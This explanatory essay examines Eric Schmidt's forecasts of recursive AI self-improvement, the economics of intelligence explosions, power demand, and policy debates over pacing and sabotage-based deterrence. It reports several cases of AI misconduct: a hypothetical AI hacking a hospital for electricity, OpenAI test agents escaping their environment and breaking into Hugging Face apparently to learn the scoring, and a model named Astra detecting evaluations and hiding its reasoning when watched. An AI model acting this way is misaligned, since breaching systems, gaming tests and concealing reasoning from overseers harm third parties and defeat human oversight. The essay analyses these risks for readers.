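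The speed falls after the first day because ideas get harder to find. The table covers a year in which the company keeps its million agents but doesn't improve them. It assumes that A normally triples in a year and that β equals λ, which is roughly what Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply.

| λ and β | Speed on the first day | Algorithmic progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times normal | 5.3 normal years |
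| 0.3 | 8 times normal | 3.9 normal years |
| 0.1 | 2 times normal | 1.8 normal years |

In each case, the speed returns to normal once A has grown a thousandfold. Better algorithms are also only one of the things that improve models. The computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so five years of algorithmic progress on the same chips amounts to a little over two years of ordinary overall progress.

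The believers expect the agents to improve too. More efficient models would let the company run more agents, or better ones, on the same chips. If research effort therefore rises in proportion to A, the growth rate depends on A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and fades if λ is smaller.

In theory, if λ is above β, A reaches infinity in a finite time, and Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for that case. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that this is a demanding condition, because each round of improvement has to take less time than the last, with the time shrinking towards zero. If the first generation of models took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years. If training and testing always took three months, the company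 could produce only four generations a year, however large each improvement was.

### Why a million agents may not equal a million researchers

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimated that about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models and the rest into experiments. If a thousand researchers could each run one experiment a day, a million agents sharing the same chips could each run one about every three years.

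The agents would have plenty of time to think between experiments, and they could use some of it to save computing by predicting results, catching mistakes before a run began, and testing ideas on smaller models. But if no amount of thought could replace the experiments, the supply of chips would limit progress and adding agents would make no difference, so λ in the equation would be close to zero.

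Economists have barely begun to measure how far thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it from how laboratories responded to changes in wages and chip prices, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a laboratory could give randomly chosen teams extra staff or computing and compare the results. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

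Agents may also duplicate each other's work. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that the more agents and computing a company applies to a problem, the more "loss and repetition" it gets. He expects AI to become central to its own development but thinks progress will be closer to linear than exponential. Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites his report.

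A different limit applies when agents can improve only part of the process. Suppose training a model has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and agents can speed up only one of them well. Even if that stage came to need no computing at all, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the neglected part holds it back. Some parts can also improve only so far. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can get at most twice as fast.

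Better algorithms may also need larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones. If the best new ideas work only at a large scale, a company with a fixed stock of chips would soon have better algorithms than it could use. Cunningham and colleagues, however, suggest that developers may have found ideas suited to large models because they were building large models, and that they might find a different kind if their computing power stopped growing.

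### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Nobody outside the companies can estimate λ and β separately with any confidence, but their ratio is easier to estimate. If A has grown steadily, the growth in research effort must have just offset ideas getting harder to find, so λ divided by β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that A and effort have each tripled every year, which makes the ratio about 1. They base the effort estimate on staff numbers at leading laboratories, which have grown two- to threefold a year, and computing, which has grown about 3.3-fold.

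If agents' research effort rose in proportion to A, a ratio of 1 would put AI on the boundary between fading and accelerating. In practice, effort depends on how much more useful each new model is to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues measure models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and find that tripling A adds about seven points. If people and chips stay the same, the better model has to roughly triple research effort for the next tripling to come as quickly, so each point has to raise effort by about 15 percent.

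Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's help to engineers was hard to distinguish from zero. Anthropic staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that feedback isn't yet strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", their term for AI speeding up its own progress without more people or chips, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

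The estimate of 9 percent a point is probably too high for the period it covers, because it relies on staff opinion and treats all research effort as staff time. If the true gain was twofold, the figure falls to 4 percent a point. METR later collected staff estimates of about a twelvefold gain for Anthropic's best internal model. A twelvefold gain over 16 points would meet the threshold, but the internal model presumably scores higher than Opus 4.8, so it would need a larger gain.

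The 15 percent threshold is no more certain, because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, which the 9 percent estimate would pass. Gundlach's figure of 2.5 times a year would raise it to about 18 percent. The published estimates are therefore too far apart to show which side of the threshold AI is on. In a note on the METR website, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

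Some of the acceleration at the laboratories may come from a one-time shift of chips to coding agents, which is a reason not to read too much into a year of fast progress. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Such growth speeds up research while it lasts, but it can't last long because the share can't exceed 100 percent.

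Another paper, published on 28 September 2026, has a much more alarmed tone. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI. According to GovAI's official summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback loop could overcome both diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating some tasks. The summary starts from the same ratio as Schmidt's example, with a few thousand people now working on the most advanced models and automation potentially adding the equivalent of millions.

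The researchers also say the evidence is preliminary. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek report that draws on Axios, says they accept that hardware limits, the difficulty of full automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. A Korean report, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협* (정, 2026), says they think that within two years AI could carry out most research projects that now take months.

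The two papers disagree less than their tone suggests, partly because they define an explosion differently. Pachocki, Clark and their co-authors define it as years of progress in months or less, while Cunningham requires growth to be self-sustaining. In the table above, the company with λ at 0.5 makes more than five years of algorithmic progress in one year without any feedback loop. That comes close to the first definition but would not meet Cunningham's, because growth is already slowing.

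### The reply from those who expect an explosion

This difference gives believers their best answer. Even if the feedback loop may fade, they can still expect superintelligence soon because a single large jump might be enough. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog post, describes a technical note on the Alignment Forum that calculates what would follow if the loop were too weak to sustain itself. The note sets the strength of the feedback at 0.7, when a runaway process needs more than 1, and assumes no added computing power. The model still gives 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation.

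Whether a jump of that size would bring superintelligence depends on how far away superintelligence is at the normal pace. If it is three or four years away, full automation would bring it within about a year. If it is fourteen years away, as far off as Erdil's median date for full automation, the jump would help but wouldn't be enough by itself. Schmidt's outer limit of ten years, counted from July 2025, falls between the two.

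Believers also argue that better researchers would ease the shortage of chips because they would need fewer experiments. A million agents no better than today's researchers would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Anthropic has compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of its human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, against 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. This is the company's own assessment, and picking a better next step is easier than picking a project. But if the figure keeps rising, the same chips will produce more progress, and estimates of λ based on past data will be too low.

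The supply of chips can also grow. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues (2026) add an economic loop, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more research. They find that this loop and the technical one can together make up for ideas getting harder to find. The economic loop already operates within individual companies, since a better model attracts customers and investors. It is slower than the software loop because it requires building factories and power stations.

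Earlier booms show that progress can speed up even as the effort rises. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites writing, printing and digital networks as inventions that let more people contribute while each had less work to repeat. AI agents that share every result instantly might have the same advantage on a larger scale.

Forecasters gave such a speed-up modest odds a year before most of this evidence appeared. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert put the chance that effective computing, which combines chips and algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029 at 20 percent. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with an unusually good record, put it at 8 percent. Evidence since then has mostly favoured the experts' higher estimate.

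### Electricity and money

Schmidt thinks electricity will run short before anything else does. He described a 92-gigawatt shortage at the Abundance Summit and said the figure came from his testimony to Congress. *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), submitted to a House committee on 9 April, doesn't include that figure or any other national total. It mentions plans for data centres of one to ten gigawatts and computing that might need a hundred times more energy.

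Futurism's *Power Hungry* quotes Schmidt as telling Congress that he expected an extra 29 gigawatts of electricity demand by 2027 and 67 more by 2030, a total of 96. Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025) reports that he rounded the total to 90. He credited the projection to "many people", so the study behind it is unidentified. Futurism also quotes him as saying that the industry's share of electricity generation would rise from 3 percent to 99 percent, presumably a slip for 9.

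The 92-gigawatt figure therefore seems to have started as a forecast of new demand and later been described as a shortage. New demand would equal the shortage only if nobody built new power stations. Schmidt supported the shortage claim by saying that America was building "essentially zero or one" nuclear plants, but gas and solar plants can also supply data centres.

Schmidt's comparison of 92 gigawatts to sixty power plants assumes 1.5 gigawatts per plant, which gives 61 plants. At the hearing he assumed one gigawatt per plant, which would give 92. At his price of $50 billion per gigawatt, building 92 gigawatts of data centres over five years would cost more than $900 billion a year, between four and five times what Google was spending in 2026.

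At the same hearing, David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary, cited an independent projection by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that data centres could use up to 12 percent of US electricity by 2028, up from 4.4 percent in 2023, according to R&D World. The country uses roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 450 gigawatts, so 12 percent is about 55 gigawatts, some 35 more than in 2023. Schmidt's figure of 29 gigawatts by 2027 is near the top of the laboratory's range because it starts from a later year. Demand would have to grow much faster after that to reach his 2030 total. The laboratory made its projection before the boom of 2026, so it may be too low.

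A 92-gigawatt power shortage would slow the progress the consensus predicts less than Schmidt's emphasis suggests. He said that a modern AI chip draws about two kilowatts. If each of the million agents needed a whole chip, they would draw two gigawatts, as much as five of the 400-megawatt data centres he calls standard. That would cost one company about $100 billion, but two gigawatts is only about a fiftieth of the shortage. The grid can probably supply the agents. It would have more trouble supplying the experiments and the ever-larger training runs, which are also where the software argument is weakest.

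Money and local opposition could slow construction too. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled after local protests in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. At Schmidt's price, that would pay for less than two gigawatts. The economists worry more that investment will outgrow the economy. If leading companies keep multiplying their computing power every year, they will eventually "run out of GDP" unless AI makes the economy grow quickly enough to cover the cost.

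### From checkable work to everything else

Even explosive progress in AI research might not produce superintelligence in Schmidt's sense, because the agents would be improving at work that a computer can check. In his written testimony, Schmidt expected these abilities to spread to other fields when developers combined "superintelligent mathematical tools" with models that are good at ordinary language. The combined systems could then make discoveries in physics and economics.

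Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which the rest of the economy can use. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so progress there could accelerate while the broad ones lagged. They think this is the more likely outcome in the near future. AI might solve one long-standing mathematics problem after another while messier fields advanced slowly.

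AI research has the same division. Checking whether a change makes a model run faster takes minutes, but finding out whether a new design is better may require a large training run. Models already tend to beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but the models seldom succeed at complicated debugging. If agents improved only the parts that can be tested quickly, the self-improvement loop might stall before it reached other fields.

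For work without an automatic test, developers have to rely on human judgment or on another model trained to imitate it. This works well for ranking two summaries of a report, but less well for comparing two plans to reorganise a hospital, because the judges may not know which plan is better until years after one is carried out. A model trained on their opinions can learn to persuade them without learning how to run a hospital.

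Economic data so far are consistent with a gap between narrow and broad progress. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. But firms that haven't reorganised around AI would give the same answers even if the models were excellent, so the survey doesn't show whether the cause is weak models or slow adoption.

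Believers' case doesn't depend on the abilities transferring to other fields by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a narrow system, improving at an accelerating rate and working only to raise its benchmark scores, might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while people use it. Such a method would matter most in fields where examples are scarce and tests are slow, and it would supply part of what LeCun and Schmidt think is missing.

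That discovery would remove one obstacle, the amount of practice a system needs. It wouldn't make cells grow faster, shorten a clinical trial or show which of two government policies would have worked. A system could become the best AI researcher in the world by 2028, as Clark's forecast allows, and still have to wait for such evidence as human researchers do.

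## What Schmidt concludes about safety

Schmidt fears the moment when an AI system starts to choose for itself what to learn and what to do next. That moment would come before an intelligence explosion, and his fear doesn't depend on one. For now, people have to tell a system to learn, and they can control it by changing or withdrawing that instruction. In the Washington talk of April 2025, he said that computers that improve themselves and learn to plan will no longer "have to listen to us".

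Al-Sibai was struck by how calmly Schmidt spoke. She contrasted him with the doomers, who expect superintelligence just as soon and want to stop it. Schmidt complained that society doesn't understand where AI is heading. "There's no language for what happens with the arrival of this," he said, which is why he considers AI under-hyped.

### The eye of the needle

In the same talk, Schmidt called the danger the "eye of the needle" problem. He said people have to get through it "without killing yourself and killing everybody else" to reach what he called the promised land of AI. Conor McGlynn, a doctoral candidate in public policy at Harvard, quotes the remark in an essay for Compact magazine. Schmidt accepts both the benefits that believers promise and the danger that doomers fear. He also assumes that humanity has to go through this danger, which some of his critics dispute.

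Schmidt described one way it could go wrong in an earlier talk at Harvard, which Nikola, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, had quoted by spring 2024. "If you were an evil person," he said, you would simply tell a computer to learn everything, try really hard and start right now. The computer learns French, science and politics. At some point it learns about electricity, decides it needs more, and hacks into a hospital to take the hospital's supply.

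The computer in this story takes the electricity because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, not to hurt patients. AI safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. Schmidt leaves out some steps, since the computer would also need access to outside networks and the skill to break in. Still, the story shows why he worries about a system that directs its own learning, even if its original goal was harmless.

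At the Abundance Summit in March 2026, Schmidt used "Start. Now learn everything" to begin his definition of real recursive self-improvement, which the leading laboratories are trying to achieve. In the earlier talk, he had used almost the same instruction as an example of what an evil person would type.

### Who would call a halt

At Harvard in December 2025, Schmidt said that somebody would have to "raise their hand" and say "We just went too far," but he didn't say who. The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying "it is not agreed to where that point is." He wanted people to stay in charge rather than hand control to the computer.

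His earlier Harvard talk suggests that he wasn't counting on the laboratories to stop scaling once self-improvement begins. Nikola posted the passage because it bears on whether people can trust them to do so. In it, Schmidt said that most people in the industry who have thought about the question expect "a very serious regulatory response", which made sense to him, but he didn't say that the laboratories would stop. He also said that people would "unplug them all" if computers began talking to each other and rapidly growing more intelligent. By December 2024 his condition was simpler. Confino (2024) reports in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* that Schmidt said people should "seriously think about unplugging it" once a system could improve itself, and that someone had to be ready to do so.

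The regulatory response had not come by the autumn of 2026, although the industry was asking for help. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when the heads of several AI companies backed a slowdown in September, President Trump rejected it on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, wrote that companies that really wanted to slow down should do so without asking permission, according to the Israeli outlet ynet in *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* (2026).

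Schmidt could reply that self-improvement in his strict sense hasn't begun, so the condition for a response hasn't been met. But a government that waited until then would be writing its first rules for a system that could already improve itself without instructions.

That leaves the companies themselves, and OpenAI did stop much of its development work for two weeks in August 2026. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains why such pauses are rare and short. A company that holds back gives its rivals time to release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to go first. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework even allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

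Whoever raises a hand also needs evidence that a system has gone too far, and that evidence is getting harder to collect. Rodriguez describes safety tests of OpenAI's model Astra, in which the model recognized about half the time that it was being tested. When the testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. So even if everyone agreed where Schmidt's point was, they might not notice when a system had passed it.

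### Waiting for a small disaster

Schmidt doubts that warnings alone will make governments cooperate. At the Abundance Summit, Diamandis asked whether he still believed, as he had said earlier, that the world might need a "modest Chernobyl-like death event" before it took the danger seriously. Schmidt said he did, but that he was "not endorsing that" and meant it as a description, according to The Singju Post. He had in mind a biological or nuclear attack carried out with help from AI systems, "hopefully a small one".

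He imagined that the leaders of China and the United States would then meet, admit that they disliked each other and were in brutal competition, and agree that they were all in it together on this issue. "My sense is that will happen, but I don't know when," he said.

He bases this on what he has seen of governments, which he says are extremely busy and, in democracies, follow public sentiment. Blundin, on stage with him, recalled that someone in the audience had asked a member of Congress the year before how much time Congress spent talking about AI. Blundin put the figure at far less than 1 percent.

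The history of Chernobyl partly supports Schmidt. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September, in the middle of an arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union had both signed a convention that obliges countries to give early warning of nuclear accidents. But the convention only required them to share information and did not limit the reactors or weapons that either could build.

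People sometimes agree on safety precautions without a disaster to force them, as biologists did for new DNA technologies at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites this example but doubts that the AI industry will follow it, because "commercial rivals rarely hold back". It points to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus, and people died. Schmidt's pessimism is more plausible for companies racing for profit than for a conference of scientists.

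The weak point in his expectation is that the disaster would be small. An engineered disease wouldn't stop spreading just because it had killed enough people to make the two presidents meet. An attack might also drive the two countries further apart, if each suspected that the other's model had made it possible. And there may be little time to learn from a disaster. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks it unlikely but realistic that humanity could lose control of its future during 2027. Schmidt was making a prediction, not proposing a plan, but if he is right, governments have good reason to draft their agreement before a disaster happens.

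### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an incident tested part of this expectation. OpenAI agents that were being tested on their hacking skills got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

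The agents behaved much like the computer in the hospital story. They weren't assigned to break into another company, but doing so would have helped them with their assignment. Schmidt had also warned in March that combining agents could have unpredictable effects, especially if they came from incompatible vendors, though these agents all came from one company.

Nobody died in the break-in, which was far milder than the tragedy Schmidt had imagined, but it still alarmed the industry. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, citing the break-in and the growing use of AI to build its successors. Governments were unmoved at first. Trump refused, and China's Global Times, a newspaper close to the government, called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" designed to hold China back.

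Less than two weeks later, the two governments agreed to talk. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

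The two leaders had a meeting something like the one Schmidt described, without a tragedy to prompt it. That counts against the claim that a tragedy is necessary, though Schmidt had said only that it "may take" one. It is hard to tell how much the break-in contributed to the meeting, because the summit also covered trade. The result looks like a weaker version of the agreement after Chernobyl. The two countries now have a way to tell each other about accidents, but it doesn't restrict what their companies build.

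### "I'm not suggesting slowing anything down"

Schmidt ended the Abundance Summit session by saying, "I'm not suggesting slowing anything down." He wanted to shape the technology and make sure that "we don't cross lines". The line he named was harm to children. He had said earlier that it was "just not okay" for 13-year-olds to kill themselves because of a language model. A few minutes before his closing remarks, he had said he wanted the United States to win the AI race and do "whatever it takes".

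This is hard to reconcile with his other statements. He treats superintelligence within a few years as possible and has described extinction as one of the risks on the way. He expects someone to have to call a halt, but doesn't want to slow down before then. His position is consistent only if people can set limits and enforce them while developers work at full speed. That may be possible with chatbots for teenagers, because a company can change a product after release. It is less likely with self-improvement, where the dangerous step could happen inside a laboratory before anyone outside knew about it.

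Schmidt's answer is partly that no government or single company can stop AI. Taken literally, this leaves open whether several could stop it together, and the meeting of leaders he imagines would be pointless if they couldn't. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called it a "particular form of lazy thinking" to portray superintelligence as inevitable. Wang also found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Schmidt would probably agree about control, but he treats the pace of AI development as something to adapt to.

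Employees of AI companies have proposed a middle way. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. They wanted the option to buy time, not an immediate slowdown, and said the world lacks that option because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

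Schmidt said at Harvard that someone would have to raise a hand, but according to the letter's signatories, nobody would then have a way to act on it. He could support their request and still oppose slowing down now.

Amodei went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

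1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states.

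Amodei doesn't want to halt training, but he argues that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave safety researchers "even an extra year or two". Sam Altman agreed and said "pace" didn't mean stopping. According to ynet, Altman thought even a 10 percent risk of catastrophe was unacceptable, and promised that OpenAI would write a safety case before any training run likely to make its models much more capable.

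Schmidt doesn't seem to have publicly answered the letter or the essay, but his response to an earlier proposal suggests what he might say. In 2023, when other technology leaders called for a six-month pause, he opposed it "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). He wanted the industry's leaders to agree on guardrails instead (Fox Business, *Former Google CEO says AI pause would 'simply benefit China'*), so he would probably accept Amodei's evaluators. His objection about China has little force against the letter, which asks for an international effort, but it does apply to the limits on progress in Amodei's second step.

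The argument that a slowdown would let China catch up is stronger if the American lead is small. InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of Schmidt's October 2026 podcast puts China about six months behind. If that is right, American companies that slowed down alone for a year or two would lose the lead well before the slowdown ended. Amodei's answer is to restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft. The summary also mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese developers keep up partly by distilling American models, slower American progress would slow them down too, because they would have less to copy.

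Amodei has since moved closer to Schmidt, at least in his wording. In a second essay at the end of November, he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Because America's lead is far shorter than that, he wants to pause AI research immediately and try to negotiate a deal with China. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

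| Position | Pace | China |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, March 2026 | No slowdown, but some lines that companies may not cross | A competitor to beat, until a disaster forces cooperation |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Develop the means to slow down | Part of an international effort |
| Amodei, September to November 2026 | Slow down enough to gain a year or two, without a pause | Must not overtake the democracies |
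| Lifland, December 2026 | Pause now | Negotiate a joint slowdown |

Schmidt concludes from the short American lead that the United States must not slow down, while Lifland concludes from it that the country can't make AI safe without China. Lifland's conclusion is stronger if the risk of losing control is as serious as Schmidt's needle metaphor implies, because winning the race wouldn't help a country that couldn't control what it had built. Schmidt's is stronger if the main danger is a rival's use of AI, and he has supported deterrence between states to counter it.

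Since September, his public remarks have promoted AI more than they have urged restraint. In the October podcast, according to InternetUA, he contrasted America's habit of running as fast as possible and correcting mistakes along the way with European rules that he said make it impossible to build large AI start-ups. The November elections showed growing public hostility to AI, and in an Axios interview afterward he said that the industry did "a terrible job of marketing our benefits". TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem* quotes his explanation: "We talk about all the negatives without talking the positives." This is the closest he has come to answering colleagues such as Amodei, but it criticizes their tone and does not address their argument. TechRadar replied that millions of people have used chatbots and can appreciate the benefits while still being unhappy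 with the results.

Mark reproduces an unconfirmed post that quotes Schmidt as saying in late November that self-improvement is "occurring now". If he did say that, then by his own earlier reasoning somebody should already be raising concerns.

### The dispute over the promised land

Amodei and Lifland both accept that AI could bring great benefits, but they disagree with Schmidt about how to reach them safely. McGlynn, whose essay was out by March 2026, doubts the goal itself. He observes that doomers and optimists (sometimes called "boomers") disagree mainly about the odds of getting there safely. Both groups think the goal is worth reaching, which he regards as a matter of faith.

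He takes the idea from Lewis Mumford, an American critic of technology who wrote about a "myth of the machine", the belief that technical development is inherently connected with the improvement of human life. People who hold this belief credit technology with its benefits and blame its harms on misuse or carelessness. McGlynn compares this to theodicy, the part of theology that tries to explain evil without blaming God. For example, when students let a chatbot think for them, people conclude that the schools are out of date.

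McGlynn's evidence that technology has made life worse is thin. He points out that people in advanced societies marry less, have fewer children and have fewer close friends, but he concedes that there is no clear causal link. He also mentions fertiliser, penicillin and a rise in American life expectancy from 41 years to more than 77. Someone who expects more benefits after that record is extrapolating, as the believers claim to do, which doesn't require faith.

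But none of those inventions was thought to carry a risk of extinction, so their record can't show that such a risk is worth taking. McGlynn has a stronger case here, because the danger a reasonable person would accept depends on the size of the reward. Schmidt himself has asked whether AI will bring flying cars or only recipes in the style of Emily Dickinson, and a reward as small as the recipes wouldn't justify risking human extinction.

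Schmidt hasn't replied to McGlynn either, but he would probably point to the end of the Abundance Summit session, where he said that society relied too much on "people like me" and that experts in politics, history, psychology and ethics should help keep AI in line with human values. He also runs an informal group that discusses the subject every week. McGlynn probably wouldn't accept this. He objects even to the common aim of realising the benefits of AI while reducing its risks, because it assumes the benefits exist. McGlynn could also cite Schmidt's remark about marketing as an example of the myth, since Schmidt blamed public hostility on how the industry describes AI rather than on what AI does.

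Schmidt and McGlynn are closer on what people stand to lose. Schmidt told the Harvard students that there was "no higher duty than to preserve human agency and human freedom". McGlynn thinks that people are already giving up their agency through "gradual disempowerment", as they come to value speed and efficiency above everything else. If he is right, people could hand over one small decision after another, each for a sensible reason, and never reach the point Schmidt describes, at which somebody raises a hand to say that they have gone too far.

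## What Schmidt concludes about policy

Some of Schmidt's advice to governments depends on the San Francisco consensus being right about the timeline. His plan to deter a race to superintelligence is useful only if AI that does its own research could soon give one country a large and sudden lead. More electricity, more skilled immigrants and faster adoption of ordinary AI would help the United States even if superintelligence were decades away. The case for controls on chip exports depends partly on the timeline.

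| Proposal | Aim | Value if superintelligence is decades away |
|---|---|---|
| Threaten to sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence | Prevent a race | Little, since there would be no bid to deter |
| Restrict China's access to advanced chips | Keep the American lead | Smaller, and American chip makers still lose sales |
| Expand the grid and power generation | Supply data centres | High, though less new capacity would do |
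| Make it easier for AI scientists to immigrate | Attract talent | High |
| Spread existing AI through the economy | Raise productivity | Higher than if superintelligence were close |
| Publish strong American open-weight models | Win users who would otherwise choose Chinese ones | High, and the dangers come later |

### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

Schmidt published his plan for deterrence in March 2025, a month before the Washington talk on the San Francisco consensus. His co-authors were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes the believers' central idea seriously. It describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class AI research at a hundred times human speed, and then ten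 thousand copies of it. Together the copies would do the work of a million researchers, the same number as in the thought experiment Schmidt tells on stage. The paper calls this an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without people. No laboratory is known to have reached this closed loop.

Other governments would fear a recursion because of its speed. China and the United States may be only months apart in AI, and at the ordinary pace of research a gap of months matters little. But a country whose research ran ten times as fast would make five years of progress in six months. It might use that lead to develop weapons its rivals couldn't counter, perhaps including a way to disable their nuclear forces. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the strategy written without Schmidt, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that an American promise to use superintelligence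 peacefully would not reassure Russia. Even allies would have reason to worry, because a system that designs its own successors might escape the control of the country that built it.

Schmidt and his co-authors therefore expect a threatened government to attack the project before it succeeds. It could spy on the laboratory, covertly tamper with the work, disable the data centres or their power supply with a cyberattack and, as a last resort, bomb them. If every major power knows that its rivals can do this, none can count on completing a bid for dominance. Schmidt and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to attack because the other would retaliate.

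MAIM works only while AI projects are easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think they are, because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. To keep projects exposed, states would avoid hardening them in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance. They would also tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, and eventually allow inspections.

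For the same reasons, *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a Manhattan Project for AGI, a government crash programme of the kind that a congressional commission had recommended in November 2024. The wartime project could hide much of its work in the New Mexico desert. A modern one would need enormous data centres, which take years to build and are visible to satellites, so China would have warning and time to respond. Fortune (2025) reported the concern that such a push "could backfire". Schmidt and his co-authors don't expect a voluntary halt to work either, since neither side would trust the other to keep to it without a way to detect and stop violations.

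### Objections to deterrence

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they point out that AI advanced at a "digestible pace" from 2022 to 2025, with China about six months behind. China could also steal the finished model, and nuclear powers could probably protect enough of their missiles to strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursive self-improvement could break this pattern. In a comment on the article, one defender of the strategy accepted that states would have less reason for sabotage if the gap were sure to stay small. MAIM thus depends less on when superintelligence arrives than on how sharply progress would accelerate, which growth economists can't yet estimate well.

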